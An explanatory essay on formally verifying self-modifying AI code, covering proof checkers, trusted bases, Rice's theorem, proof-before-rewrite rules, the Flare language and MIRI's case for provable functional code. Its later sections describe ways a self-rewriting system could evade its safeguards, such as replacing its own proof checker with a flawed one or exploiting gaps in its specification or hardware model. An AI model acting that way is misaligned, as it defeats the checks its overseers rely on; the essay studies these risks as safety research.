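# Formal verification of self-modifying AI code and the choice of implementation language

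## What it means to prove a program correct, and what changes when the program rewrites itself

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precisely stated requirement, with a machine checking each step of the proof. Unlike a test, which runs the program on some inputs, a proof covers all of them. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, traces proofs of program correctness back to Alan Turing in 1949 and the first tools for developing them to 1972.

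Proving programs correct became a topic in AI safety because of a worry about self-modifying programs, which change their own code or replace themselves with a new program while running. An AI system that did this well might go through many versions that no human had read. Some early writers hoped that the builders of the first such systems would choose a programming language in which proofs about code are practical, so that each new version could come with a proof that it still kept to its limits. How much the language can help depends on what such a proof involves, which a very small program is enough to illustrate.

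### A heater and its proof

A controller reads the room temperature t, in degrees Celsius, and sets the power of a heater, in watts:

power(t) = min(100, 5 × (20 − t))

Here min returns the smaller of its two arguments. The controller sets the power to 50 watts at 10 degrees, 75 watts at 5 degrees, and 100 watts at 0 degrees and below. The wiring cannot take more than 100 watts, so power(t) ≤ 100 must hold for every t. This requirement is the specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Proving the program correct means proving that it meets its specification.

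The proof has two steps. First, min(a, b) ≤ a for all a and b, because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than either of them. Second, substituting 100 for a and 5 × (20 − t) for b gives the specification. The argument doesn't depend on the value of t, so it holds at every temperature, including those nobody will test.

The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. At 25 degrees the formula gives −25 watts, which no heater can deliver, yet the proof is still valid. A controller that returns 0 at every temperature also meets the specification, even though it never heats the room. Ringer and colleagues describe a slightly larger example, a program that decides whether a piece of text matches a pattern. They write down rules for what "matches" means and build a program that provably follows them. Because the rules might contain mistakes, they also connect the program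 to a separately written theory of the same patterns. This kind of cross-check can reduce the difference between what people wrote and what they meant, but no proof can eliminate it, because what they meant is not a formal object.

A reader can check a two-step proof by eye. For longer proofs, people use a proof assistant such as Lean, HOL or Coq (now Rocq), which is software in which people or AI systems write proofs. Its proof checker, often called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. Designers try to keep the kernel small enough to read. HOL Light's kernel has only several hundred lines, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). The rest of the software can be large and full of bugs without harm because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a verification project in Lean, explains, the kernel rejects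 any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. So nobody has to trust the author of a proof. This is most of the attraction for AI, since a system whose motives and competence are in doubt can still produce a useful proof.

People still have to trust the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold. For the heater this includes the checker and its logic, the compiler that turns the formula into machine code, the processor that runs it, and the specification. The list is longer in practice. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Coq that its output behaves as the source code prescribes. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what CompCert's users must still trust, including Coq's logic, a few added axioms, Coq's own implementation, the formal descriptions of C and of assembly language,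 and some unproved translation code at either end of the compiler. Verification is still worthwhile. Ringer and colleagues report that a tool for generating test programs found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.

A trusted base can contain bugs, too. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), which settles a mathematical question by a large computer search, states that its own trusted base may have some. The search program is outside that base because a separate checker, which has been proved correct, verifies the certificate that the search produces.

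### When the limit sits in a shared variable

Suppose now that the programmer stores the limit in a variable that other routines can change:

power(t) = min(limit, 5 × (20 − t))

The variable limit starts at 100. The old argument still proves that power(t) ≤ limit, but only that. Proving that power(t) ≤ 100 also requires limit to be at most 100 whenever the controller reads it, and the controller's own code doesn't guarantee this. If a defrosting routine in the same program sets limit to 120, the controller will then set the power at −10 degrees to min(120, 150), which is 120 watts, even though the heater formula hasn't changed.

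The repair is to prove that limit is at most 100 at the start and that no routine that writes to it leaves it above 100. Each of these routines needs its own proof, including any added later. Even these proofs may not be enough if routines run at the same time, because one may briefly raise limit above 100 and the controller may read it before that routine lowers it again. In a language like C, a routine can also overwrite limit without naming it, by writing past the end of a neighbouring list, so searching the code for the variable's name will not find every routine that can change it.

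A side effect is anything a piece of code does besides returning a result, such as changing a shared variable. Programs in imperative languages such as C and Python normally work through side effects, as sequences of commands that change stored values. In a functional language such as Haskell, programmers build programs mainly from functions whose results depend only on their inputs. *Why Functional Programming Matters* (Hughes, 1984) gives the standard account of the benefits. A variable never changes once it has a value, and a function call does nothing except compute its result, so one can replace any variable with its value, or the reverse, wherever it occurs. The two-step proof about the heater used this kind of replacement when it put 100 in place of a. Replacing a shared variable with its value is valid only if nothing has written to the variable in the meantime.

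Hughes himself thought this a poor advertisement. A list of things that functional programs lack, he wrote, makes the functional programmer sound like a medieval monk who denies himself pleasures in the hope of becoming virtuous. The real gain in his view was modularity, and in particular functions that take other functions as arguments. That turns out to help with proofs as well. Define

capped(f, t) = min(100, f(t))

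where f is any function from temperatures to numbers. The two-step proof shows that capped(f, t) ≤ 100 whatever f may be, so long as f returns an answer at all. One proof then covers every heater formula that anyone will ever put inside the cap.

Types add something further. A type is a label recording what kind of value a piece of code takes and what kind it returns, and in many languages the compiler checks these labels before the program runs. At the least, this stops the heater formula from receiving a word where it expects a number. Haskell's types also record side effects: a function that changes something outside itself ordinarily carries a mark to that effect, so the compiler can separate the functions that might disturb limit from those that cannot. (Haskell does have escape hatches, and a verifier would have to forbid them.)

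In Coq, a type can express a program's whole specification. Ringer and colleagues give their pattern-matching program a type that requires it to return, for each pattern and text, a proof that they match or a proof that they do not. Checking types is therefore the same as checking proofs. The drawback is that Coq accepts only functions that always finish, since its logic would otherwise be inconsistent, and in harder cases the programmer has to prove that they finish.

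Engineers can still prove imperative code correct, and have done so for sizeable C programs. The language changes how much they have to prove and how much of the program they have to examine to find what needs proving.

### Rewriting only with a proof

Suppose the controller can also rewrite its own formula. If the room warms up too slowly, for example, part of the program might look for a better one. Under the proof-before-rewrite rule, the changed program replaces the old version only after a proof checker has accepted a proof that it meets the specification.

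One candidate is min(100, 8 × (20 − t)), which gives 80 watts at 10 degrees where the old formula gave 50. Its proof is the old proof with 8 in place of 5, and the checker accepts it. Another candidate is 8 × (20 − t), without the cap of 100. It gives 120 watts at 5 degrees, so it fails the specification. In a sound logic, everything that can be proved is true, so there is no proof that this candidate passes. The checker rejects it, however persuasive the argument submitted with it.

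The rule also rejects some harmless changes. In a greenhouse that never falls below 8 degrees, the uncapped formula would never return more than 96 watts, but the rule still rejects it because the specification covers every temperature. The designer could weaken the specification to cover only t ≥ 8, but the trusted base would then include the greenhouse's insulation. The rule also doesn't require a change to be an improvement, so the controller that always returns 0 passes immediately.

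This arrangement has worked outside AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had an operating system accept small programs for filtering network traffic from untrusted sources, provided each came with a proof that it respected a published safety policy. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed with no further supervision. Necula and Lee generated all the proofs automatically, even though they wrote the filters in assembly language, which is very different from Haskell. But the filters were short and the policy was simple, and they named automating proofs in general as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

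### Why Rice's theorem does not defeat the rule

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a well-known result that appears to rule all this out. In effect, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. The result applies to "never exceeds 100", but not to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

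The heater example shows why. For any program M and input w, we can build a controller that ignores the temperature, runs M on w, and returns 150 if M ever finishes. The controller's output exceeds 100 exactly when M finishes on w. A procedure that could decide whether any given controller's output ever exceeds 100 could also decide whether any given program finishes on any given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program and input.

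Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right verdict on *every* program, but it does not rule out proofs about a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, answers one of the arguments that nobody can show an advanced AI system to be safe. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, so its behaviour is entirely predictable.

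The proof-before-rewrite rule needs a checker that never accepts a bad proof, and checking a finite proof line by line is a routine computation. The system rejects any candidate that arrives without a proof, so it doesn't have to determine whether every possible program is safe. Whoever proposes the change has to find the proof, and can choose to propose only changes simple enough to prove safe.

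Melo, Máximo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They argue that no verifier can judge every possible system, but that combining components with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties, yields an unlimited number of systems that don't need to be verified afterwards. One of their constructions generalizes the capped heater by adding a function that checks each output and substitutes a harmless one if the output fails the check. This works for any model that is guaranteed to halt. They concede that writing the checking function is the hard part, so the problem of specification remains.

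Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues the opposite in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He treats self-modification as an operation that turns one program into the next, and uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next step. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The undecidability result looks right, but the conclusion is too strong. His proof assumes that the operation turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. An operation that installs only candidates proven safe in a sound logic never does this. For example, the heater that moved from 5 to 8 changed its behaviour and kept its guarantee.

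Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes takes a system outside his theorem, but says this somewhat reduces its capacity to improve. He is persuasive about that loss. A system that must attach a proof to each change will forgo safe changes whose proofs are too long to find or check. It must also wait for each proof to be checked, because a new version that starts running earlier acts without a certificate until the check is done. His theorems do not settle how much a capable system would lose this way, which is an empirical question.

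### Changing the program and changing its checker

The self-modifying heater has a formula that sets the power and a checker that decides which formulas to install. If the first version meets the specification and rewrites change only the formula, every later version meets it too, because each installation preserves it. The formula must not be able to alter the checker, which is also stored data that a stray write could change. *Metamath Zero* (2019) raises this problem for ordinary proof assistants, where a kernel that shares a process with other code is only as reliable as all of that code. It runs the kernel in a separate process, which the operating system isolates from the other code.

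But a system that can improve all of itself would eventually try to improve the checker, if only to make it faster. Suppose the new checker has a flaw and skips a step. Nothing goes wrong at first, because the heater formula hasn't changed and still respects its limit. Then someone proposes 8 × (20 − t) again with a bad proof, and the new checker accepts it. To prevent this, the old checker would have to require a proof that every proof the new checker will ever accept has a true conclusion.

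Such a proof has to cover both the logic and the code that implements it, which *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) distinguishes when describing what users of a proof assistant trust. Certifying the code is demanding in itself. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) finds that certifying even a small, well-specified kernel depends on many properties of the underlying type system. Löb's theorem also limits what a proof system can establish about its own reliability. These difficulties make replacing the checker the harder of the two kinds of rewrite.

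## Flare (2001), a language meant to let an AI edit its own code

To rewrite itself, with or without a proof, a program must be able to read and change its own code. In July 2001 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, launched a project to build Flare, a language that would make this easy. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a year old, and its declared purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

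The project's home page (Singularity Institute, 2001) named the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin as leader and said the team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The institute's team page listed five people, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, in charge of specifications and architecture. Two of the design documents carry the note "Not written by Dmitriy Myshkin", and Yudkowsky, given his role, probably wrote them. An overview for programmers (Singularity Institute, 2001) said that no implementation existed and asked readers to pretend that the text had come through a wormhole from the future. Timelines Wiki dates the project's cancellation to 2003. The project seems to have produced no working version, so Flare shows what its designers wanted from a language but not how well the language would have worked.

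### Programs as lists and programs as trees

The model for any such language was Lisp, which John McCarthy invented at MIT in 1958. Programs and data in Lisp are both lists in parentheses, so, as the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* explains, a program can treat another program, or itself, as data. The heater formula from the previous section looks like this in Lisp:

```
(min 100 (* 5 (- 20 t)))
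```

The first item in each list names an operation, and the rest are the things it applies to. A program can try 8 in place of 5 by going through the list and replacing one item. A C program would have to edit a text file and recompile it. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) called Lisp the best language ever for this purpose.

The Flare proposal criticized Lisp's lists because the meaning of an element depends on its position. In (- 20 t), for example, t is subtracted from 20 because 20 comes first. A remark that the wiring sets the limit of 100 can't be put in the list after the 100, because min would then receive the remark as an extra argument. In *Re: PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky (2001) challenged Samantha Atkins, who had defended Lisp on a mailing list, to explain how anyone could add an element to the list '(plus 2 2) without breaking it.

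Flare would store programs as XML, a text format that puts each piece of content between opening and closing tags that name it. An element's role comes from its name and the information the system has about that name, so other code can ignore an element it doesn't recognize. The role can also depend on the object that contains the element. In *Flare vs LISP*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the example of "sentence", which could mean one thing inside a "prison" object and another inside a "speech" object.

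The overview shows a module named "society" adding a fact to an object that some other module created. The programmer writes one line:

```
person%.status = 19
```

Underneath, the tree gains a branch:

```
<human>
  <name>Bob Smith</name>
  <p-society>
    <status>19</status>
  </p-society>
</human>
```

The branch that starts with "p-" is a compartment belonging to the society module. It is hidden from other modules unless they search for such compartments. The institute called a language with this property "annotative" and thought annotative programming might succeed object-oriented programming as the dominant style.

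Programs would work the same way. People would write them in FlareSpeak, a notation resembling Python, and an editor would turn that into the tree. In the style of the Singularity Institute's samples, the heater might look like this:

```
num power(num t)
        postcondition
            returned <= 100
    return min(100, 5 * (20 - t))
```

A postcondition is a statement that must be true when the function returns. The deeper indentation marks it as a note about the code. One possible tree follows, with invented element names, because the institute meant to settle the real ones almost last:

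```
<method>
  <name>power</name>
  <postcondition>
    <at_most> <returned/> <num>100</num> </at_most>
  </postcondition>
  <return>
    <min>
      <num>100</num>
      <times>
        <num><p-tuning><note>slow in winter</note></p-tuning>5</num>
        <minus> <num>20</num> <var>t</var> </minus>
      </times>
    </min>
  </return>
</method>
```

A tuning module has attached a remark to the number 5 itself without changing what the formula computes. Another program could find the limit by reading the method's postcondition. Ideally, the running program's state, such as the current values of its variables, would also be a tree that programs could inspect, though the institute doubted that even its own AI project would need that much.

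When a newcomer asked about Flare on a Lisp discussion group in August 2001, nearly all the replies were scornful (Conley, 2001, *Representing code as XML*). Kaz Kylheku gave the most careful reply. He argued that Lisp programmers type almost the same tree that the machine works on, so code that rewrites code looks like the code it rewrites. A Flare programmer would type FlareSpeak but would have to write transformations in terms of the XML. A transformation might also produce a tree that corresponds to no legal line of FlareSpeak. As an example, Kylheku asked what an editor should print if a program added a fourth part to the header of a C "for" statement, which has three.

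Kylheku was wrong to think that the translation ran only one way, since the Singularity Institute's *Idioms of Flare* describes a plan to store only the tree and regenerate the text whenever someone opened the program. His main point still holds, because the institute required every editor to display every valid program, but that doesn't settle which trees are valid. Flare's advantage over Lisp was also smaller than the institute believed. Lisp programmers can agree on a format with named slots and put remarks in one of them. Yudkowsky conceded that lists could hold annotations, though each case would take extra work. In the tree above, the meaning of "minus" still depends on the order of the 20 and the t inside it.

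### What the institute asked of the language

The project's home page said Flare would let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code" without researchers first having to become compiler specialists. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) attributed the quotation to Yudkowsky. *Goals of Flare* estimated that 90%, or perhaps 97%, of self-improving AI is cognitive science and has little to do with languages. It predicted that the language would matter most at the start, while the AI was still too weak to work directly on machine code.

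The same document describes how such a beginner would change a function. The beginner declares that the function has no side effects, uses the attached notes to work out what the function does, and edits the tree. It then runs the new version, catches any error raised by a broken declaration, and measures the result against tests stored with the code.

None of these steps is a proof, and neither *Goals of Flare* nor *Idioms of Flare* requires one. The safety features they describe are mostly invariants, conditions that the interpreter checks while the program runs. The idea came from the language Eiffel. The institute wanted invariants everywhere but warned that they use a great deal of computing power, so programmers might switch them on only while debugging. For critical code, it suggested having the interpreter introduce random mutations during debugging, so that programmers could add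 checks until something caught each error. It also named control of side effects as the reason for Haskell's popularity, but drew no conclusion about proofs. The institute's researchers did not recommend Haskell or Scheme for the sake of provable code until later.

A run-time check covers only the cases that actually occur, as the heater example shows. Suppose the controller tries the uncapped formula 8 × (20 − t) and tests it at temperatures from 8 to 20 degrees. The highest output is 96 watts, so the postcondition holds in every test. The room also warms faster than before, so the controller keeps the change. On the first night at 5 degrees, the formula gives 120 watts. If checking is on, the interpreter raises an error, which protects the wiring but leaves the room without a working controller unless somebody has written code to handle the error. If checking has been switched off to save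 computing power, the wiring gets 120 watts. The proof-before-rewrite rule would have prevented the controller from installing this formula.

Run-time checks do have the advantage of working on code that nobody understands well enough to prove anything about. A young AI would presumably write a lot of such code while experimenting on itself.

### Why code that is easy to edit can be hard to prove things about

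Some of Flare's features would have helped a later team add proofs to it, such as storing a specification in a known place in the tree, which is what a proof tool needs. But the features that set Flare apart from other languages would have made adding proofs harder. The clearest example is what the institute called interception.

An interception is a note that a module attaches to an element to change how the element behaves. Whenever anything reads the element, the interpreter calls a procedure specified by that module. The procedure may observe the read, alter the value, or supply a different one. According to *Idioms of Flare*, code that uses the element can detect the interception only through the element's behaviour.

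A defrosting module could attach an interception to the first 100 in the heater's formula, so that it reads as 120 when the room is below −5 degrees. At −10 degrees the heater would again get 120 watts, as it did when the limit was a shared variable. With a shared variable, a verifier at least knew to look for routines that might write to it. The formula now still contains the number 100, but in Flare even a written number can change its value. The old proof is valid only if no module ever intercepts, replaces or rewrites this element, which is a claim about the whole program, including modules loaded later.

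Flare's types would not make the proof possible, because static types were optional and the interpreter would usually treat a declared type as one more invariant to check. The information behind an element's name could also change at run time.

Letting programs read source code also makes proofs harder, even if nothing modifies the code. Proofs about programs constantly replace one expression with an equal one, such as min(100, x) with min(x, 100). That replacement may not be safe if another function can read the source and act on what it finds. Mitchell Wand proved an extreme case in *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (1998). In a very small language whose functions can inspect the source of their arguments, two pieces of code are interchangeable in every context only if they are identical apart from the names of their local variables. A prover can therefore safely simplify almost nothing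 in that language.

The institute knew that interceptions were dangerous. *Idioms of Flare* says that without tight control "the code will melt down" and the programmers will go insane. It proposes rules for whole programs, such as "our code does not use interceptions". An enclosing element could also refuse to recognize interceptions, so that adding one had no effect. If a heater formula were sealed this way and its code were also closed to rewriting, the old two-step proof could apply again, but nothing could edit the formula while it ran.

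The difficulty comes from changing code in place while other code depends on it, so I would not blame storing code as data. A prover also has to take programs apart, and a tree or a list suits it better than text. ACL2, a well-known theorem prover, is built around a subset of Lisp without side effects. A self-modifying system could avoid much of the difficulty by freely editing a copy of its code, freezing the copy, proving that it meets the specification, and only then installing it. Flare's designers wanted programs to be modifiable at run time wherever feasible, a goal that favors changing code in place.

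### Replicode and MeTTa

Two later languages for self-programming systems made similar choices. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson published Replicode in 2013. A Replicode program is a short rule that runs when data matching its pattern appears in memory. Rules are stored in the same memory as data, so one rule can match another and produce new rules. AERA, the system that Nivel, Thórisson and their colleagues built on Replicode, learned to take part in a simple television-style interview by watching people conduct one. Replicode offers little support for formal proof. AERA tracks how often each of its learned models predicts correctly and stops relying on those that fail too often, but this evidence covers only situations the system has met. An open-source version, OpenAERA, was still a research system in the mid-2020s, mainly in Thórisson's circle in Reykjavik.

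Ben Goertzel and colleagues are developing MeTTa for OpenCog Hyperon, a project to build general AI. It looks much like Lisp. A function's definition is an equation stored in a database that the program can search, add to and delete from as it runs, so self-editing is an ordinary operation. But if the controller adds the equation for 8 × (20 − t) without deleting the old capped one, MeTTa uses both and returns two values for the power at 5 degrees, 75 and 120. Proving a limit on the output would require knowing every equation for "power" that the database will ever hold.

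MeTTa offers more support for proof than Flare or Replicode. Its types can express logical statements, and a value of a type stands for a proof of the statement, much as in Coq. But MeTTa's types are optional, and its functions don't have to finish, as Coq's do, so a MeTTa program that passes the type check is much weaker as a proof. The language was still experimental in 2025, with several implementations under development. To get a guarantee closer to Coq's, developers would have to restrict what MeTTa programs may do or have a separate proof checker examine the code before it runs.

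## Why MIRI hoped for provable code in a functional language (2005 to 2014)

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ten years after it gave up on Flare, whose designers had wanted code that an AI could easily edit. In 2013 Louie Helm, a MIRI staff member, advised future researchers to learn Haskell or Scheme because he wanted code that people and machines could prove things about. His advice appears in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013), a list of 22 university courses for anyone who hoped to work on Friendly AI, MIRI's name for AI whose benevolent motivations stay stable while it improves itself.

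Most of the courses are in mathematics, since Helm had concluded that Friendly AI was mostly a mathematical problem. In the entry on functional programming, he wrote that the first self-modifying AIs "will hopefully be written in functional programming languages". This was a hope as much as a forecast, and he gave no evidence that the builders would choose Haskell or Scheme. MIRI had no way to make them, so Helm could only encourage people who might one day build such an AI to learn a functional language.

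His reasons are spread over two entries, one on functional programming and one on automated program verification. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Imperative languages such as C++ and Python get all their power from side effects.
2. Because of side effects, no machine can efficiently check imperative programs for safety or correctness.
3. Programmers who write in a functional style can use theorem provers to help verify that their code matches its specification.
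4. Large programs that nobody has formally verified are reliably full of errors.
5. An incorrectly designed AI could cause a disaster, so its builders should take extreme care.

Storing the heater's limit in a shared variable made the heater much harder to prove safe, which is the kind of problem Helm had in mind.

But the argument doesn't depend on the AI rewriting itself, and would apply equally well to aircraft software. Self-modification adds to the risk because each rewrite is another chance to go wrong. Yudkowsky had explained in 2005 why he thought this called for proof.

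### Long proofs and long chains of rewrites

Yudkowsky made the argument in a mailing-list comment that Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, later quoted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). He compared an AI that rewrites itself to a team of engineers proving a processor design correct. He wrote that no known algorithm could find such a proof by itself in the age of the universe, but that a machine can verify the whole proof if people choose the lemmas, the intermediate statements that break the problem into manageable parts. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could both choose the lemmas and verify the proofs for its own rewrites.

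Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. A manufacturer can't send out a patch for a chip with 155 million transistors, so it makes sense to prove the design correct beforehand. People would miss errors in a proof of ten billion steps, but a machine can check every step. Hunt's *Hardware Verification & Big Theorems* gives an example of what such proofs establish, using a processor called the FM9801. The specification of its instruction set, which defines what each instruction should do, takes about 900 lines and handles one instruction at a time. The design takes 3,300 lines because it works on several instructions at once and guesses which ones will come next. Jun Sawada used the ACL2 prover to prove that the design always computes the same results as the specification.

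Yudkowsky was interested in the fact that a checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, provided the logic is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An ordinary chain of reasoning gets weaker with every step because each step might contain a new mistake, but the steps of a checked proof have no separate chances of failure.

For a limit like the heater's, consistency is enough. Suppose a logic proved that 8 × (20 − t) never exceeds 100. At 5 degrees the formula gives 120, and any logic strong enough for arithmetic can also prove that by following the calculation. The logic would then contain a contradiction, so it would be inconsistent. For claims that something will eventually happen, the logic has to be sound, because a consistent logic can prove that a program finishes when it actually runs for ever, and no finite calculation exposes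 the mistake. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, therefore used the stronger condition that the axioms are true.

The importance of separate chances of failure is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a system rewrites itself n times and that each rewrite has a chance p of introducing a fatal error, independently of the others. The chance that the system survives them all is

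(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

where the approximation holds when p is small. With a million rewrites and a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error in each, np is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%. With a billion such rewrites it is practically zero. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, np can be no more than about 0.01, so each rewrite may carry a risk of only about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

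Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explained why an AI should treat rewrites of its own code more strictly than other decisions. If a tactic fails in the world, the AI can revise its beliefs and try another, but a rewrite may damage the part of the system that would have detected the failure. The AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophic error.

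Testing can't plausibly establish a risk as low as 10⁻¹¹. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tests without a failure, so each rewrite would need about 300 billion tests. At a million tests a second, that takes three and a half days, and a billion rewrites tested one after another would take more than nine million years. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the system will meet later, which nobody can guarantee for a system that is becoming more capable. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky therefore ruled out statistical testing for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals. He suggested that something like mathematical reasoning might suit certain kinds of rewrite at some stages of development, but he didn't ask for a proof of everything.

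This argument relies on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that every rewrite carries the same risk, when a system that gets better at checking its own work might make later rewrites safer. Suppose the first rewrite carries a risk of 1%, the second 1/2 of 1%, the third 1/3 of 1%, and so on. The chance of surviving a billion rewrites is then about 81%. If the risk falls faster, with the square of the number of rewrites, the system has a 98% chance of surviving however many it makes. A long series of rewrites therefore doesn't have to end in disaster even without proofs, but avoiding disaster this way requires the system's checking to improve steadily, and nobody had shown how to ensure that. Most of the danger would also fall in the early rewrites, while the system was still weak at checking.

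The other assumption is that checked proofs do not each carry a separate chance of failure. But a proof checker runs on a physical computer, and a random memory fault could make it accept a bad proof. Suppose, for illustration, that this happened to one bad proof in ten million. A system that submitted a billion bad proofs would install about a hundred of them. Engineers can easily reduce this risk by checking each proof on two separate computers. If the computers' faults are independent, the chance that both accept the same bad proof is one in a hundred trillion, and the expected number installed out of a billion falls from 100 to 0.00001.

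### The error that every rewrite shares

Checking twice does nothing for a mistake in the specification, because both computers check against the same one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the specification permits something disastrous. If this chance arose afresh with each rewrite, the system would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred of them. But all the rewrites use the same specification, which is either right or wrong, so the chance that it is right is 95% however many there are. The chances of survival compare as follows:

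| Chance of a fatal error | 100 rewrites | 1 million rewrites | 1 billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million, separately in each rewrite | 99.99% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 10⁻¹¹, separately in each rewrite | over 99.999% | 99.999% | 99% |
| 5%, shared by all rewrites | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Proof can move a system from the top row towards the middle one, but it does not change the bottom row. A system with both a 5% shared risk and a risk of 10⁻¹¹ in each rewrite would have about a 94% chance of surviving a billion rewrites.

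The harm a wrong specification does may depend on how much the system rewrites itself, although the bottom row is based on the assumption that such a mistake is eventually fatal. Suppose the heater's wiring can take only 90 watts, but somebody wrote 100 in the specification by mistake. In a room that never falls below 5 degrees, the original formula never gives more than 75 watts, so nothing goes wrong. The controller then proposes min(100, 8 × (20 − t)), which warms the room faster, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. At 5 degrees this formula gives 100 watts and the wiring overheats, so the mistake does harm only after the controller changes its formula. A system that searches hard for improvements is likely to find many places where the specification allows more than it should.

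Muehlhauser's October 2013 post made the general point with examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to break his encryption scheme would also have an efficient way to factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's proof was still valid, but his formal requirements hadn't covered this trick. Attackers have also broken systems by measuring the power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while it encrypts.

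Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had detected.

Muehlhauser concluded from these cases that two doubts would remain about any AI whose builders claimed to have proved it friendly. The builders can't be certain that the specification captures everything they care about, or that the proof is free of errors. Machine checking greatly reduces the second doubt. Boldyreva and colleagues wrote their proof for human readers, and a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. The remaining risk lies in the checker and the rest of the trusted base, which people can examine once and then use for every proof. The first doubt has no such remedy. Muehlhauser thought that specifying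 friendliness would be much harder than specifying security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, and people are notoriously bad at philosophy.

He summed up MIRI's position by saying that a Friendly AI might work if its builders prove it correct, and definitely won't if they don't. The first claim follows from his examples, but the second needs an argument that the post doesn't give. The accumulation of risk over repeated rewrites supports it only for a system whose risk per rewrite stays roughly constant, and many complicated systems have worked without a proof.

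### What the proof would be about

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody can guarantee the outcome of an agent's actions, but that people might be able to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. Their example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could have worked out from Deep Blue's code that it would win, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions. The guarantee would also cover how the agent rewrites itself, since this happens inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. Some critics assumed that MIRI wanted to prove that an AI would have good effects on the world, and dismissed the whole idea as absurd. Such a proof would need a correct theory of the world, including all the people in it, and Yudkowsky and colleagues had already disclaimed it.

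For example, one can prove from the heater's formula that it never supplies less power in a colder room, but not that the room will reach 20 degrees, because somebody may leave a window open.

MIRI's own writers had caused some of the confusion. Muehlhauser wrote that the staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", and that he couldn't find an example of Yudkowsky using it. A year later he added several near misses that a reader had sent him. In one, from December 2008, Yudkowsky said the only way he could see to build a Friendly AI involved "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". Being noncatastrophic is a much weaker requirement than being correct, and a rule requiring a proof before each rewrite could enforce it.

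Even a guarantee about what an agent is trying to do is harder to state than the chess example suggests. The rules of chess define winning exactly, and Deep Blue's memory held the whole board, but most goals concern things outside the computer. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an agent that is supposed to produce as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a particular arrangement of atoms. The agent's model of the world might be a program that predicts what the agent will observe, and somebody would have to say which features of the running program correspond to atoms. This gets harder if the agent replaces a model based on atoms with one based on quantum physics. Builders could prove that every version of the agent tries to increase a variable called "diamond" without knowing whether the variable still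 represents diamond.

The chip's predictability also has limits. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search tried to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search wouldn't have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A proof about a program also uses a simplified model of the hardware. An AI looking for faster code might find a rewrite that works only because of a physical effect the model leaves out, and a proof based on that model could be valid and still give the wrong prediction.

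Muehlhauser said in a footnote that MIRI didn't expect to have to verify an entire AI. Early systems might consist of layers, and their builders might design only the top control layer so that people could prove things about it. The cap on the heater is such a layer, because it works even if nobody understands the formula inside it.

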